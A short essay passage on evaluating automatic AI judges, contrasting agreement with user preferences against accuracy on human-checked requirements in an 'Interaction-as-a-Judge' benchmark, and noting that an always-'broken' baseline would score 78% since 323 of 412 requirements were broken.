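People ask ELI5 questions because they want to understand something, and their reaction to an answer is direct evidence of whether it seems to help. This is the best argument for keeping human preference as one standard. A company that wants to know which answers its users will choose should also test its automatic judge against users' choices, even when those choices are poor. But a judge's success at predicting those choices doesn't show that it can assess accuracy.

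*Interaction-as-a-Judge* tests automatic judges of websites and games on two separate datasets. One contains users' preferences, and the other contains requirements that people have checked, such as whether a player can stand on a platform. Letting an AI agent try out the software raised agreement with the preferences from 65.6% to 69.1% and accuracy on the requirements from 77.0% to 81.6%.

The second pair of figures looks better, but 323 of the 412 requirements were broken. If the score counts each requirement equally, a judge that always answered "broken" would score 78%. Accuracy is more meaningful when measured against a firmer standard, but it still has to be compared with the accuracy of a simple rule like this one.
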